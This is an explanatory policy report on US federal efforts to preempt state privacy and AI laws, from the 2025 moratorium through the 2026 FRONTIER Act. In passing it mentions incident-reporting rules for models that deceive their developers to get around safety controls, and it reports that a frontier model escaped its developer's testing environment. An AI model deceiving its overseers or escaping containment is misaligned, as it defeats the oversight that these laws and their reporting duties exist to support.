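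The effect is smaller in other states. In 2022, ten state attorneys general signed California's letter against the federal bill. Four years later, officials from about a dozen states signed a similar letter against the SECURE Data Act, warning that preemption would leave privacy law "frozen in time" (Hawaii Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs, *SECURE Data Act Letter*, 2026). Over the same period, the number of states with comprehensive privacy laws grew from five to 22. Opposition grew far more slowly, even though the new bill was much weaker than the 2022 one. Party loyalty probably kept some Republican attorneys general from criticizing a Republican bill, but many states also had less to lose than California.

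Some privacy advocates argue that weak, similar state laws make a federal law less likely. They told The Record that companies were promoting these laws to kill momentum in Congress while creating a national standard without a federal law. If 21 states have nearly the same rules and companies can accept them, a federal law offers companies little additional relief and could be stricter. *Big Tech Lobbyists Scoring Big Wins in State Legislatures*, published in The New American, relayed a 2023 Politico report that the trade association NetChoice had dropped a national privacy standard from its lobbying disclosures. That would fit the advocates' argument, but NetChoice told The Record a few months later that it was still pushing for a national standard.

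The ACLU of Northern California's *Big Tech is Trying to Burn Privacy to the Ground* argues that companies use a different strategy, in which they first get weak laws passed in many states, then complain about the patchwork and use the weak laws as leverage to get rid of the strong ones. The SECURE Data Act fits this account better. House Republicans promoted it as following a "successful model" that Republican and Democratic states had already adopted, and many companies embraced it.

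The two accounts are compatible. Weak state laws can make companies less eager for a federal law and make a weak federal law look normal. Companies would then be in no hurry to compromise, but would happily accept a federal law that overrode stricter state laws if its terms suited them. This may help explain why the 2022 bill, introduced when only five state laws were in place, got further than any bill has since.

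If so, stricter state laws should put more pressure on industry, and some states are moving that way. In September 2026 Delaware's governor signed a ban on selling sensitive data unless the sale is "strictly necessary" for something the customer has requested. The advertising industry opposed the ban (MediaPost's *Delaware Governor Signs Law Restricting Sale Of Sensitive Data*, 2026). Maryland already bans all sales of sensitive data. But the trend is uneven. Even in California, Governor Newsom vetoed a bill to ban these sales (Consumer Reports' *California governor vetoes bill banning the sale of sensitive consumer data*), and no state passed a new comprehensive privacy law in 2025.

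When Congress acts may matter as much as how strict the state law is. Congress overrode California's spam law before it took effect, when companies already feared the cost but nobody had yet used the new rights. Congress had a similar opportunity with the state's privacy act between its passage in June 2018 and its start date of January 1, 2020, but the leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee put forward their competing proposals only in the last weeks of that period. Since then, companies have built systems to comply, Californians have used their new rights, and the state has created an agency to defend them. State laws on the most advanced AI systems are newer, so fewer people and institutions depend on them.

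The recent deal on children's online safety comes closest to matching the example's prediction about floors. Many states had passed laws on the subject, some of them strict, and in June 2026 the House committee's leaders agreed on a federal floor. Republicans also needed Democratic votes, so it's unclear how much the cost of the state laws persuaded them. There is no comparable deal on general privacy, where state laws are more alike and companies have had longer to adjust.

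## Why did attempts to block state AI laws without a federal standard fail?

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried twice to stop states from regulating AI. Their main proposal was a moratorium, a temporary ban on state AI laws with no federal standard to replace them. After both attempts failed, President Trump turned to lawsuits and threats to withhold federal money. States kept legislating, and by July 2026 three of them had laws on the safety of the most advanced AI systems.

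### What the states have passed

California acted first, when Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law covers frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. New York followed in December with the RAISE Act and later amended it to be closer to California's law. Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026.

The three laws are meant to prevent catastrophes such as a biological weapons attack or a large-scale hack. California's SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the other two laws closely follow California's definitions and thresholds.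 In Illinois, most duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, so start-ups have far fewer duties.

These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the state, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. California gives developers 15 days to report such an incident after discovering it, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. Illinois shortens the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

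| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly audit by an outside firm | No | No | From 2028 |

California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and Illinois also sets a separate limit for repeat violations (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

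Apart from the audits, the laws are "very similar", according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The Illinois auditors will check whether a company is complying with its own policies, so they could catch a developer that violates its policies but may find little wrong with one whose policies are too weak. Illinois also bars its own cities and counties from regulating AI.

Colorado's 2024 act instead required businesses that use AI to help make decisions about jobs, housing, credit or insurance, and the developers of that AI, to guard against discrimination. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* called it the broadest measure any state had enacted on such decisions. The legislature replaced the act in May 2026. According to Stateline, a state-government news service, the new version still regulates AI in "consequential decisions" but drops the ban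 on discriminatory results.

Most state AI laws are narrower. States enacted 145 AI laws in 2025, over 50% more than in 2024, according to S&P Global, which cites the tracking firm MultiState. North Dakota, for example, banned the use of AI-powered robots and drones for stalking. In 2026, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Colorado and Connecticut passed laws on chatbots. Connecticut's law bars companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18 unless they have programmed the chatbots not to encourage self-harm and given parents tools to manage their child's use.

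### The case for blocking these laws

Supporters of preemption mainly worry about conflicting rules and competition with China. The attorney general's memo in the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) quotes Trump's warning about "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", which he said would hit start-ups hardest. He has also argued that a clutter of state rules is too risky while the United States is racing China for AI superiority, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Some Republicans add that one large state can effectively regulate the whole country. In a letter, Representatives Evans and Langworthy called New York a "de facto national regulator" because the RAISE Act applies so broadly.

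The patchwork argument is weak against the three state frontier AI laws because a developer can publish one framework for all three states and report every incident by the shortest deadline. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the states have created "what is essentially a national framework". *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) instead calls the result an "emerging patchwork", and the Illinois audits will add real costs, though only for large developers.

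The argument is stronger against laws such as Colorado's original act, which affected ordinary businesses, and against the growing number of laws on particular uses of AI. But many of those laws protect children, or musicians whose voices AI can copy. A ban broad enough to end the patchwork would also remove protections that politicians in both parties wanted to keep.

The argument about China is harder to assess. Strict state rules could slow American developers, but publishing a framework and reporting incidents probably cost very little compared with training a frontier model. The argument is also against burdensome rules in general, so it does not explain why Congress should remove the state rules without passing a light federal one. Republicans in Illinois do not seem to have found it persuasive, since the state's frontier bill passed 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate,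 according to MeriTalk, a website that covers government technology.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. The ban covered state laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI or automated decision systems, with exceptions such as laws that treat AI like other technology. A state that required chatbot companies to protect children, for instance, could not have enforced that rule until 2035, and no federal rule would have replaced it.

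Because Republicans were using reconciliation, every provision had to affect the budget. Ted Cruz, the chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on broadband money. At first, a state that regulated AI would have lost access to a $42 billion fund for building internet networks. Under a later version, it would have lost access only to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, Insurance Journal reported. As written, that version would have let a state keep its AI laws by giving up a fairly small sum.

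Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, thought the threat was larger. She argued that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could refuse to approve a state's existing broadband money unless the state also accepted the new money and the moratorium attached to it (Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*).

The most important Republican critic was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed the ELVIS Act to protect artists' voices. On June 29, she and Cruz announced a compromise. Axios' *Blackburn, Cruz reach AI pause deal* (2025) reported that the deal cut the ban to five years and exempted laws on children's online safety and on people's names, images and likenesses. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the deal in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*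 and noted that it also exempted laws on deceptive business practices.

But a state could keep an exempted law only if the law did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. A company could argue that the ELVIS Act, which does not single out AI, still burdens it disproportionately and so does not qualify for the exemption. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation made the same objection, citing the ELVIS Act, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. Cantwell and other opponents also feared that social media companies would use the wording to fight thousands of pending lawsuits over harm to children. IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* reports that she called the provision "Section 230 on steroids", a reference to the law that shields websites from liability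 for what their users post.

Blackburn abandoned the compromise about a day after announcing it. On Monday evening she joined Cantwell, the Republican Susan Collins and the Democrat Ed Markey in proposing to remove the moratorium entirely, and early on Tuesday the Senate approved the proposal 99 to 1 (Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025)). The opposition was less unanimous than the vote suggests. Cruz himself voted for removal after the deal collapsed, and other supporters of the moratorium had little reason to defend it when it was bound to lose.

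### Why Blackburn changed sides

Blackburn said that until Congress passed the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy law, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens", according to the news site The 19th (2025). The Kids Online Safety Act would require online platforms to protect minors from certain harms. The Senate had passed a version in 2024, but the House had not.

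When she announced the compromise on Sunday, she said she looked forward to working with Cruz on the same two laws in the coming months. So the compromise would have restricted the states first and left the federal protections for later. By Monday night, she wanted Congress to pass the protections first.

This demand was reasonable given the record. The privacy bills of 2022 and 2024 had both failed, even though senior members of both parties had written them. A senator who gave up state protections in June 2025 in return for a future privacy law might have waited a long time for it. Congress's failure to pass a privacy law weakened the case for AI preemption because people still depended on state law and a promise of later federal action was hard to believe.

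Blackburn did not object to preemption itself, but she wanted a federal replacement before the state laws disappeared. She described the laws she wanted as "federally preemptive", and in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* she added to that list the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill against unauthorized digital copies of people's voices and likenesses.

Blackburn's explanation may be incomplete. She also had to consider Tennessee's music industry, and 37 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had spoken out against the moratorium. The lack of a privacy law doesn't explain everyone else's vote either, since many Democrats would have opposed the moratorium anyway. But Blackburn was the Republican who had negotiated the compromise, and the compromise was unlikely to survive without her support.

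Congress has still not met Blackburn's conditions. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the Kids Online Safety Act by voice vote in 2026, with changes she proposed (Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*). The SECURE Data Act, the House Republicans' privacy bill, has had only a subcommittee hearing.

The timing also mattered for AI safety. No frontier safety law was in force anywhere when the Senate voted, but Newsom signed SB 53 less than three months later. Congress had overridden California's spam law just before it took effect, but it did not act that early on AI safety.

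### The defense bill

Republicans tried again in the fall. On November 19, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that they were circulating new language to stop states from enforcing AI laws. House leaders considered adding it to the defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. Trump supported the idea.

Attaching the provision to the defense bill, which had to pass, would have avoided a separate vote on it. But the defense bill, unlike the tax bill, needed 60 votes in the Senate, and so needed Democratic support. Some Republicans also opposed the provision, including the attorneys general of Idaho, Indiana, Kansas and Louisiana, who joined Democratic colleagues in a letter to Congress published by the Illinois Attorney General. In early December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that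 the provision would not be in the bill.

Congress passed the 1998 children's privacy law as part of a large spending bill, so attaching a law to a larger bill can work. But negotiators had already agreed on what companies would have to do and how far the law would limit the states. In December 2025, there was no such agreement on AI.

### Trump's executive order

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that he considered more than "minimally burdensome". A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. He can only direct federal agencies to use powers they already have, and few of those powers related to AI.

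The order set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Institute for Law & AI expected the task force to argue mainly that existing federal regulations preempt the state laws and that the laws violate the dormant commerce clause. Courts have inferred this rule from the Constitution, and it bars states from discriminating against or unduly burdening interstate trade. The order also told the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and to deny some broadband money to the states that had them.

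The list had to include laws that violate the First Amendment by compelling AI companies to disclose information, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Issues Order Pledging to Withhold BEAD Funds From States*. Since the frontier laws work mainly through disclosure, the administration could have tried to put them on the list. But the White House said it would not target state laws that combat fraud or protect consumers and children.

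#### The lawsuits

The attorney general created the task force on January 9, 2026. The Justice Department first went to court against a state AI law on April 24, when it joined a suit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's 2024 act. The task force's role in this is uncertain, because the department did not answer when a reporter asked (Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026)).

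The Justice Department alleged that Colorado's AI law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by forcing companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes by race or sex while allowing some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Because this argument is about discrimination, it would be of little use against a law that requires safety reports. The government could not argue that a federal AI law overrode Colorado's, because Congress had not passed one.

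A few days later, a magistrate judge paused enforcement at the joint request of xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general, who expected the legislature to change the act, which it did in May. The National Law Review attributes the effort to replace the act partly to pressure from the Trump administration, so the replacement is the clearest effect the order has had. But Colorado had already postponed the act once in 2025, before the order, and the judge never ruled on whether the act was constitutional.

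The department did worse in Minnesota, which had banned "nudification" tools that use AI to turn photographs of real people into fake nude images. xAI sued there too, and *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the department had filed in the company's support. This was a strange case for the administration to choose, since it had promised to leave consumer protection alone. On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the ban while the case continues, writing that Minnesota had passed it "democratically and nearly unanimously" to protect the public from "undisputed harm" (Klasfeld, 2026, *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*).

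Neither case concerned a frontier safety law. The Justice Department created another AI task force in November, but its job is to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to Dille (2026), *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.

#### The broadband money

The funding threat concerned the $42.45 billion Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program. About $21 billion was left over after states had planned their networks, and they hoped to spend much of it on things other than construction. The order made states with onerous AI laws ineligible for these "non-deployment funds".

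The order revived, in a new form, the link between AI laws and broadband money that the Senate had rejected five months earlier. Its legal basis is also doubtful. According to the legal website Lawfare, the order relies on provisions of the 2021 broadband statute about approving states' plans and using the funds. Those provisions do not mention AI, and the Supreme Court has long required Congress to state clearly any conditions it attaches to grants to states.

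The Commerce Department has not yet tested the idea. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which runs the program, was supposed to issue its rules by March 11, 2026. It postponed them a few days before the deadline, saying it needed more time to review comments (Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026)). In June its head, Arielle Roth, promised House members guidance "this summer" (Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026)).

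A notice in early September let states use some of the money to connect homes and businesses that earlier plans had missed. It did not specify what else states could buy, and the agency said further guidance would not come right away (Neenan (2026), in *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). At the end of September, six senators, including the Republicans Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy, were still asking for that guidance (Keith (2026), in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*).

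The Commerce Department's list of onerous laws was also due on March 11 but had not appeared by late April, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). Without the list, states cannot tell which laws would cost them money. The delay has also held up funds for states whether or not they regulate AI.

California, the first state with a frontier AI law, accepted $1.4 billion in federal broadband money in November. *California accepts big broadband money from Trump* (Johnson, 2026) describes a dispute over net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. California's AI laws evidently did not stop it from getting this money. The order's threat to withhold money over AI laws may still matter, though, because it applied only to leftover broadband funds.

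#### The Federal Trade Commission

The order also told the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require AI models to alter "truthful outputs". For example, if a state made a company adjust a hiring tool because it ranked women lower than men, the administration's theory is that the adjusted ranking could be less truthful and therefore deceive the employer. Federal law would then override the state's requirement.

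The FTC missed its March deadline too, then proposed a policy statement and took comments until July 31 (Arnold & Porter, *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy*, 2026). The privacy group EPIC (2026) replied that a company does not deceive anyone by obeying a consumer protection law, and that the FTC has no authority to preempt state laws in this way. EPIC is more persuasive on deception, at least where the company tells the employer about the adjustment. The order had singled out Colorado's act as its example, but the state had repealed the relevant part by the time comments were due. The FTC did not name any conflicting state laws when Stateline asked about them.

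Finally, the order directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws (Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). Of the order's measures, this came closest to replacing state laws with a federal rule. But the commission regulates communications such as telephone service and broadcasting, and it is doubtful that Congress has given it power over AI developers.

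EPIC has opposed each of these moves. In late November it still maintained that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order may have discouraged some legislators from proposing bills, though that would be hard to detect. But the Future of Privacy Forum's Justine Gluck told the Associated Press that states had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and that Republicans had written some of them. Mary Edly-Allen, the Democrat who sponsored the Illinois frontier bill, dismissed Trump's threat: "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent."

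### The White House framework

The order had acknowledged that only Congress could fully block state AI laws, and it asked Trump's advisers to recommend a law. In March 2026 the White House published a "national policy framework" that urged Congress to preempt state AI laws that conflict with the administration's approach and to pass laws protecting children, intellectual property and free speech.

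This was closer to what Blackburn had asked for than the moratorium was, because it combined preemption with some federal protections. But those protections had little to do with the catastrophic risks that the frontier laws address. A federal law on children's use of chatbots, for example, would not require a developer freed from SB 53 to publish a safety framework.

The framework is a set of requests, so it has no effect on state law unless Congress acts. Some House members then began working to pair preemption with federal rules for AI developers. The Associated Press reported in June that their first bipartisan draft drew "withering criticism" from important members of both parties.

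## What would the federal AI safety bills of 2026 do to state law?

In 2026 members of Congress began to offer federal safety rules in exchange for limits on state AI laws. A House draft in June would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. A revised bill in July put no time limit on the ban but applied it to only three subjects. By November some members were proposing to let states go further than federal law.

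### The June draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on June 4. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft was 269 pages long and that two more members from each party joined in releasing it. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and, according to LawAI's Bullock, spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April, persuaded her to act.

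The draft's safety rules resembled the state frontier laws. Companies that train the most capable models and have more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish and follow a safety framework, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. They would also have had to report serious incidents and hire a licensed auditor (an "independent verification organization" in the draft). The auditor would have checked whether the framework was good enough and whether the company was following it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office in the Commerce Department, would have licensed the auditors. The center's budget is $15 million a year, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and the draft would have raised it to $100 million.

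Bullock thought federal rulemaking would make these duties much more effective than the state versions. California requires developers to publish a framework but has no realistic way to require a good one, and xAI complies with a cursory, general document. In Illinois, developers will pay their own auditors, and the law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Bullock expects those auditors to compete for business by being lenient. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could have set minimum standards for frameworks, and the center could have revoked a bad auditor's license. But he pointed out that the draft did not clearly require a company to act on its auditor's recommendations.

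The draft was weaker than the state laws in some respects. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that it would have given developers 15 days to report most incidents, the same as California but longer than New York and Illinois allow. The draft also left out incidents in which a model deceives its developer, and it had no equivalent of the registers of large developers that New York and Illinois require.

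In return for these rules, the draft of *The Great American AI Act* on Trahan's website would have barred states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). States would have kept their generally applicable laws, common-law remedies and rules on what happens once a company releases a model. State attorneys general could also have enforced the federal rules.

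The preemption clause and the auditing section would both have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Developers would have wanted to keep preemption and safety advocates would have wanted to keep the auditors, so both groups would have had a reason to negotiate as the deadline approached. A similar deadline helped produce the credit reporting law of 2003.

### How much would the draft have preempted?

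The answer depends on where development ends and deployment begins. The draft defines development as what a developer does to a model before releasing it, including training it, testing it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. Development also includes fine-tuning, or training an existing model further to change its behavior. Deployment means making the model available for others to use, copy or combine with other software. So choosing the training data is development, while adding a warning to a chatbot's screen is deployment. Many state laws do not clearly separate the two. For example, a state might require a company to assess the risks of a hiring tool before selling it, which could involve work on both the model and the finished product.

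Bullock argued that courts would read the clause broadly. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so he looked at how judges had treated comparable clauses on energy efficiency, air pollution, slaughterhouses and trucking. The judges had often applied a functional test, so that states could not avoid preemption by rewording their laws. If courts took that approach here, the clause would probably displace any state law that companies could realistically obey only by changing how they train or fine-tune a model, even if the state described the law as a rule on deployment.

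Out of Control, a policy newsletter, replied that Bullock had overlooked the word "model". In the draft, a model is the set of numbers that a computer learns from training data. A chatbot or hiring tool is a system built around a model, and most companies that build these systems use a model that someone else trained. State AI laws mostly regulate the systems. The draft also expressly protected state rules on the use or sale of any product that incorporates a model. The reply conceded that courts might well look at a law's practical effects, but argued that very few state laws regulate model development in practice.

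The reply is persuasive about some of Bullock's examples. He thought the draft would almost certainly preempt a Texas law that, among other things, forbids developing an AI system with the intent to produce child sexual abuse material. But the law regulates systems, and it bars the state attorney general from seeking civil penalties over a system nobody has deployed. Colorado's new law on automated decisions likewise applies mostly to companies that do not train models.

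But the draft would have reached beyond the few companies that build cutting-edge models, which are the reply's focus. Its clause covered models of any size and counted anyone who fine-tunes a model as the developer of the new version. A hospital that fine-tuned a model on its own records would have been a developer, and the draft would probably have preempted a state rule aimed at that fine-tuning.

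Three state laws show where the two readings differ.

California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train their models. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly preempt it, and the reply agreed that at least the parts about training models arguably regulate model development. Trahan's office also lists AB 2013 among the laws the draft would preempt, but objects that the law burdens start-ups and open-source developers as well as the largest companies. The draft would not have replaced AB 2013 with a similar federal rule. It required public reports on new frontier models, covering matters such as intended uses and risk assessments, but no summary of the training data.

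Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act requires companies that offer chatbots to protect minors and have a procedure for users who mention suicide. Bullock thought such a law might be preempted if companies could comply only by retraining or fine-tuning the model. The reply lists other ways to comply, including filters on the chatbot's answers, parental controls and human review, and notes that the Idaho law does not make a model's developer liable when another company's chatbot breaks the rules. The reply's argument about Idaho is stronger. But a state law requiring developers to train their models to refuse sexual conversations with minors would probably be preempted even on the narrow reading.

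Under either reading, the draft would have preempted most of SB 53, California's frontier safety law, and replaced it with similar federal duties. California could have tried to save part of the law, since a duty to report an incident involving a model already in public use arguably concerns events after deployment, which the draft left to the states. Trahan's office evidently did not intend that result, since it says the draft would "federalize" SB 53.

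| State law | Broad reading | Narrow reading | Similar federal rule in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2013, on training data | Falls | Falls, at least in part | No |
| Idaho's chatbot law | Uncertain | Survives | No |
| SB 53, on frontier safety | Falls | Mostly falls | Yes |

Trahan's office gave the clause a slightly broader reading than the one in the reply. It expected the draft to preempt part of another California law that the reply did not mention, SB 942, which requires large AI companies to watermark the images, audio and video their systems generate. A federal agency would have developed voluntary standards to replace the preempted part.

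The draft therefore went beyond one-to-one preemption, which would displace only state rules that have a counterpart in the federal law. Bullock considered one-to-one preemption a very reasonable compromise. He predicted that if the sponsors clearly limited the draft in this way, most AI safety advocates and several other groups that opposed it, such as child safety advocates, would support it or become neutral.

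Even a narrow reading would have stopped states from passing stronger laws on model development until the clause expired. Bullock thinks this matters far more than the loss of existing laws. He expects the risks to grow as models improve, and states to respond with laws that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026. Many of those laws would regulate model development directly, so the clause would block them even if "model" were read narrowly.

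### The reaction to the draft

People disagreed about what the draft would do, so they could hardly agree on whether it was a good bargain. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would leave the Illinois frontier law in place, but Trahan's office said the opposite. Sacha Haworth, who runs the advocacy group Tech Oversight Project, told the newspaper that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and gave up child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws "for nothing in return". "Nothing" was an exaggeration, because the draft had substantial rules on catastrophic risks, but it had no child safety rules to replace any state ones it overrode.

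House Democrats' AI commission wanted stronger rules and complained that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment", while the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) argued that Congress could not preempt state AI laws without a bipartisan compromise, even with Republicans in control of the government.

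Eight days after the draft came out, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock took no position on whether the decision was wise, but he objected that officials had improvised it, using powers Congress had not designed for AI and giving the company no due process. He saw this as a reason to fix the draft and pass it.

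### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. The bill, H.R. 9925, had five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). The sponsors kept the draft's rules on frontier models and dropped its sections on subjects such as education and the workforce. That same week, a frontier model had escaped from its developer's testing environment. Republican cosponsor Erin Houchin of Indiana called this "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)).

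#### What developers would have to do

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would place more duties on larger companies. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to publish a report when it releases the model, and report serious incidents to the government. A company would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also need a licensed verification organization to report, at least every six months, on whether they were controlling catastrophic risks well enough. The bill counts control as sufficient if the company ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh those risks.

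The bill fixes several weaknesses that the Future of Privacy Forum had noticed in June. It shortens the usual deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, covers models that deceive their developers, and creates a federal register of large developers. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system, but the bill does not authorize the $100 million a year that the draft had included for the federal center.

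The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development or use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days in most cases. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding of danger. Companies could challenge final orders in court. The bill would make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model for such a risk, so they could no longer improvise as they had with Fable 5. No state frontier law gives officials a comparable emergency power, so its addition makes the federal side of the bargain more valuable than it was in June.

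#### What states would lose

The sponsors dropped the phrase "specifically regulating". The new clause would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosing how they manage catastrophic risks, having outsiders audit or verify that work, and reporting safety incidents. The bill's main federal duties cover the same three areas. States could still regulate how businesses use AI, protect minors from harmful uses of AI, and decide how their own agencies buy it.

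This change would alter the outcome for two of the three state laws. AB 2013 would probably survive, because a general summary of training data is not a disclosure about catastrophic risk. Idaho's chatbot law would survive because it protects minors. The main duties in SB 53 would still be preempted. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) confirms that the sponsors were targeting SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois.

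The bill is therefore much closer to one-to-one preemption. But it has no sunset, so the states would lose these powers permanently unless Congress changed the law. The draft would have taken more powers from the states, but only for three years.

The state and federal rules also do not cover exactly the same companies. Suppose a company has trained a frontier model, has annual revenue of $600 million and has spent $800 million on AI development over three years. Illinois would require it to publish a safety framework because its revenue exceeds $500 million. The federal bill would not, because the company has spent less than $1 billion, and Illinois could no longer enforce its own requirement. But the federal bill would cover some companies that Illinois exempts, such as a start-up with little revenue that has spent $2 billion on AI.

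This gap could grow, because the Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. If better training methods let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models would fall outside the federal duties. States could not fill the gap with their own reporting rules, because the preemption clause protects developers of AI models of any size.

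Some state duties could also end months before the federal duties that replace them begin. The preemption clause has no delayed start, but developers would have a year to publish their first federal frameworks, and the government would have 180 days to set up a system for incident reports. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which praised the bill overall, wanted state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements were ready. The sponsors could prevent the gap by adding a start date to the clause.

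The word "new" may also cause disputes, because it could mean any duty that goes beyond the federal law or only one a state adopts after the federal law passes. Under the second meaning, California could argue that SB 53 survives because it was already in force. The sponsors' summary suggests otherwise, but courts give more weight to a statute's text. One more sentence in the bill would resolve the ambiguity.

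#### Who changed their minds

The narrower clause won over several critics of the June draft. Bullock, who had considered that draft harmful on balance, called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he still wanted some changes and thought it would be hard to pass. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, found it "meaningfully better" than the draft. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, liked that it focused on a handful of companies and left everyone else alone.

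Rep. Lori Trahan's office selected these favorable comments for *What They're Saying*. They show that some skeptics became more supportive, but not how many opponents remained. None came from a company that develops frontier models.

Other groups were less satisfied. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticized the remaining preemption and the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. The June draft had protected employees who reported violations of federal AI law, and *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, called those protections the draft's best-thought-out provision. The new bill lets members of the public report incidents confidentially but does not stop a company from firing an employee who does so. The omission matters less in California, where most of the relevant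 employees live, because whistleblower protection is not one of the three preempted subjects and the state's own protections would probably survive.

### The Senate talks

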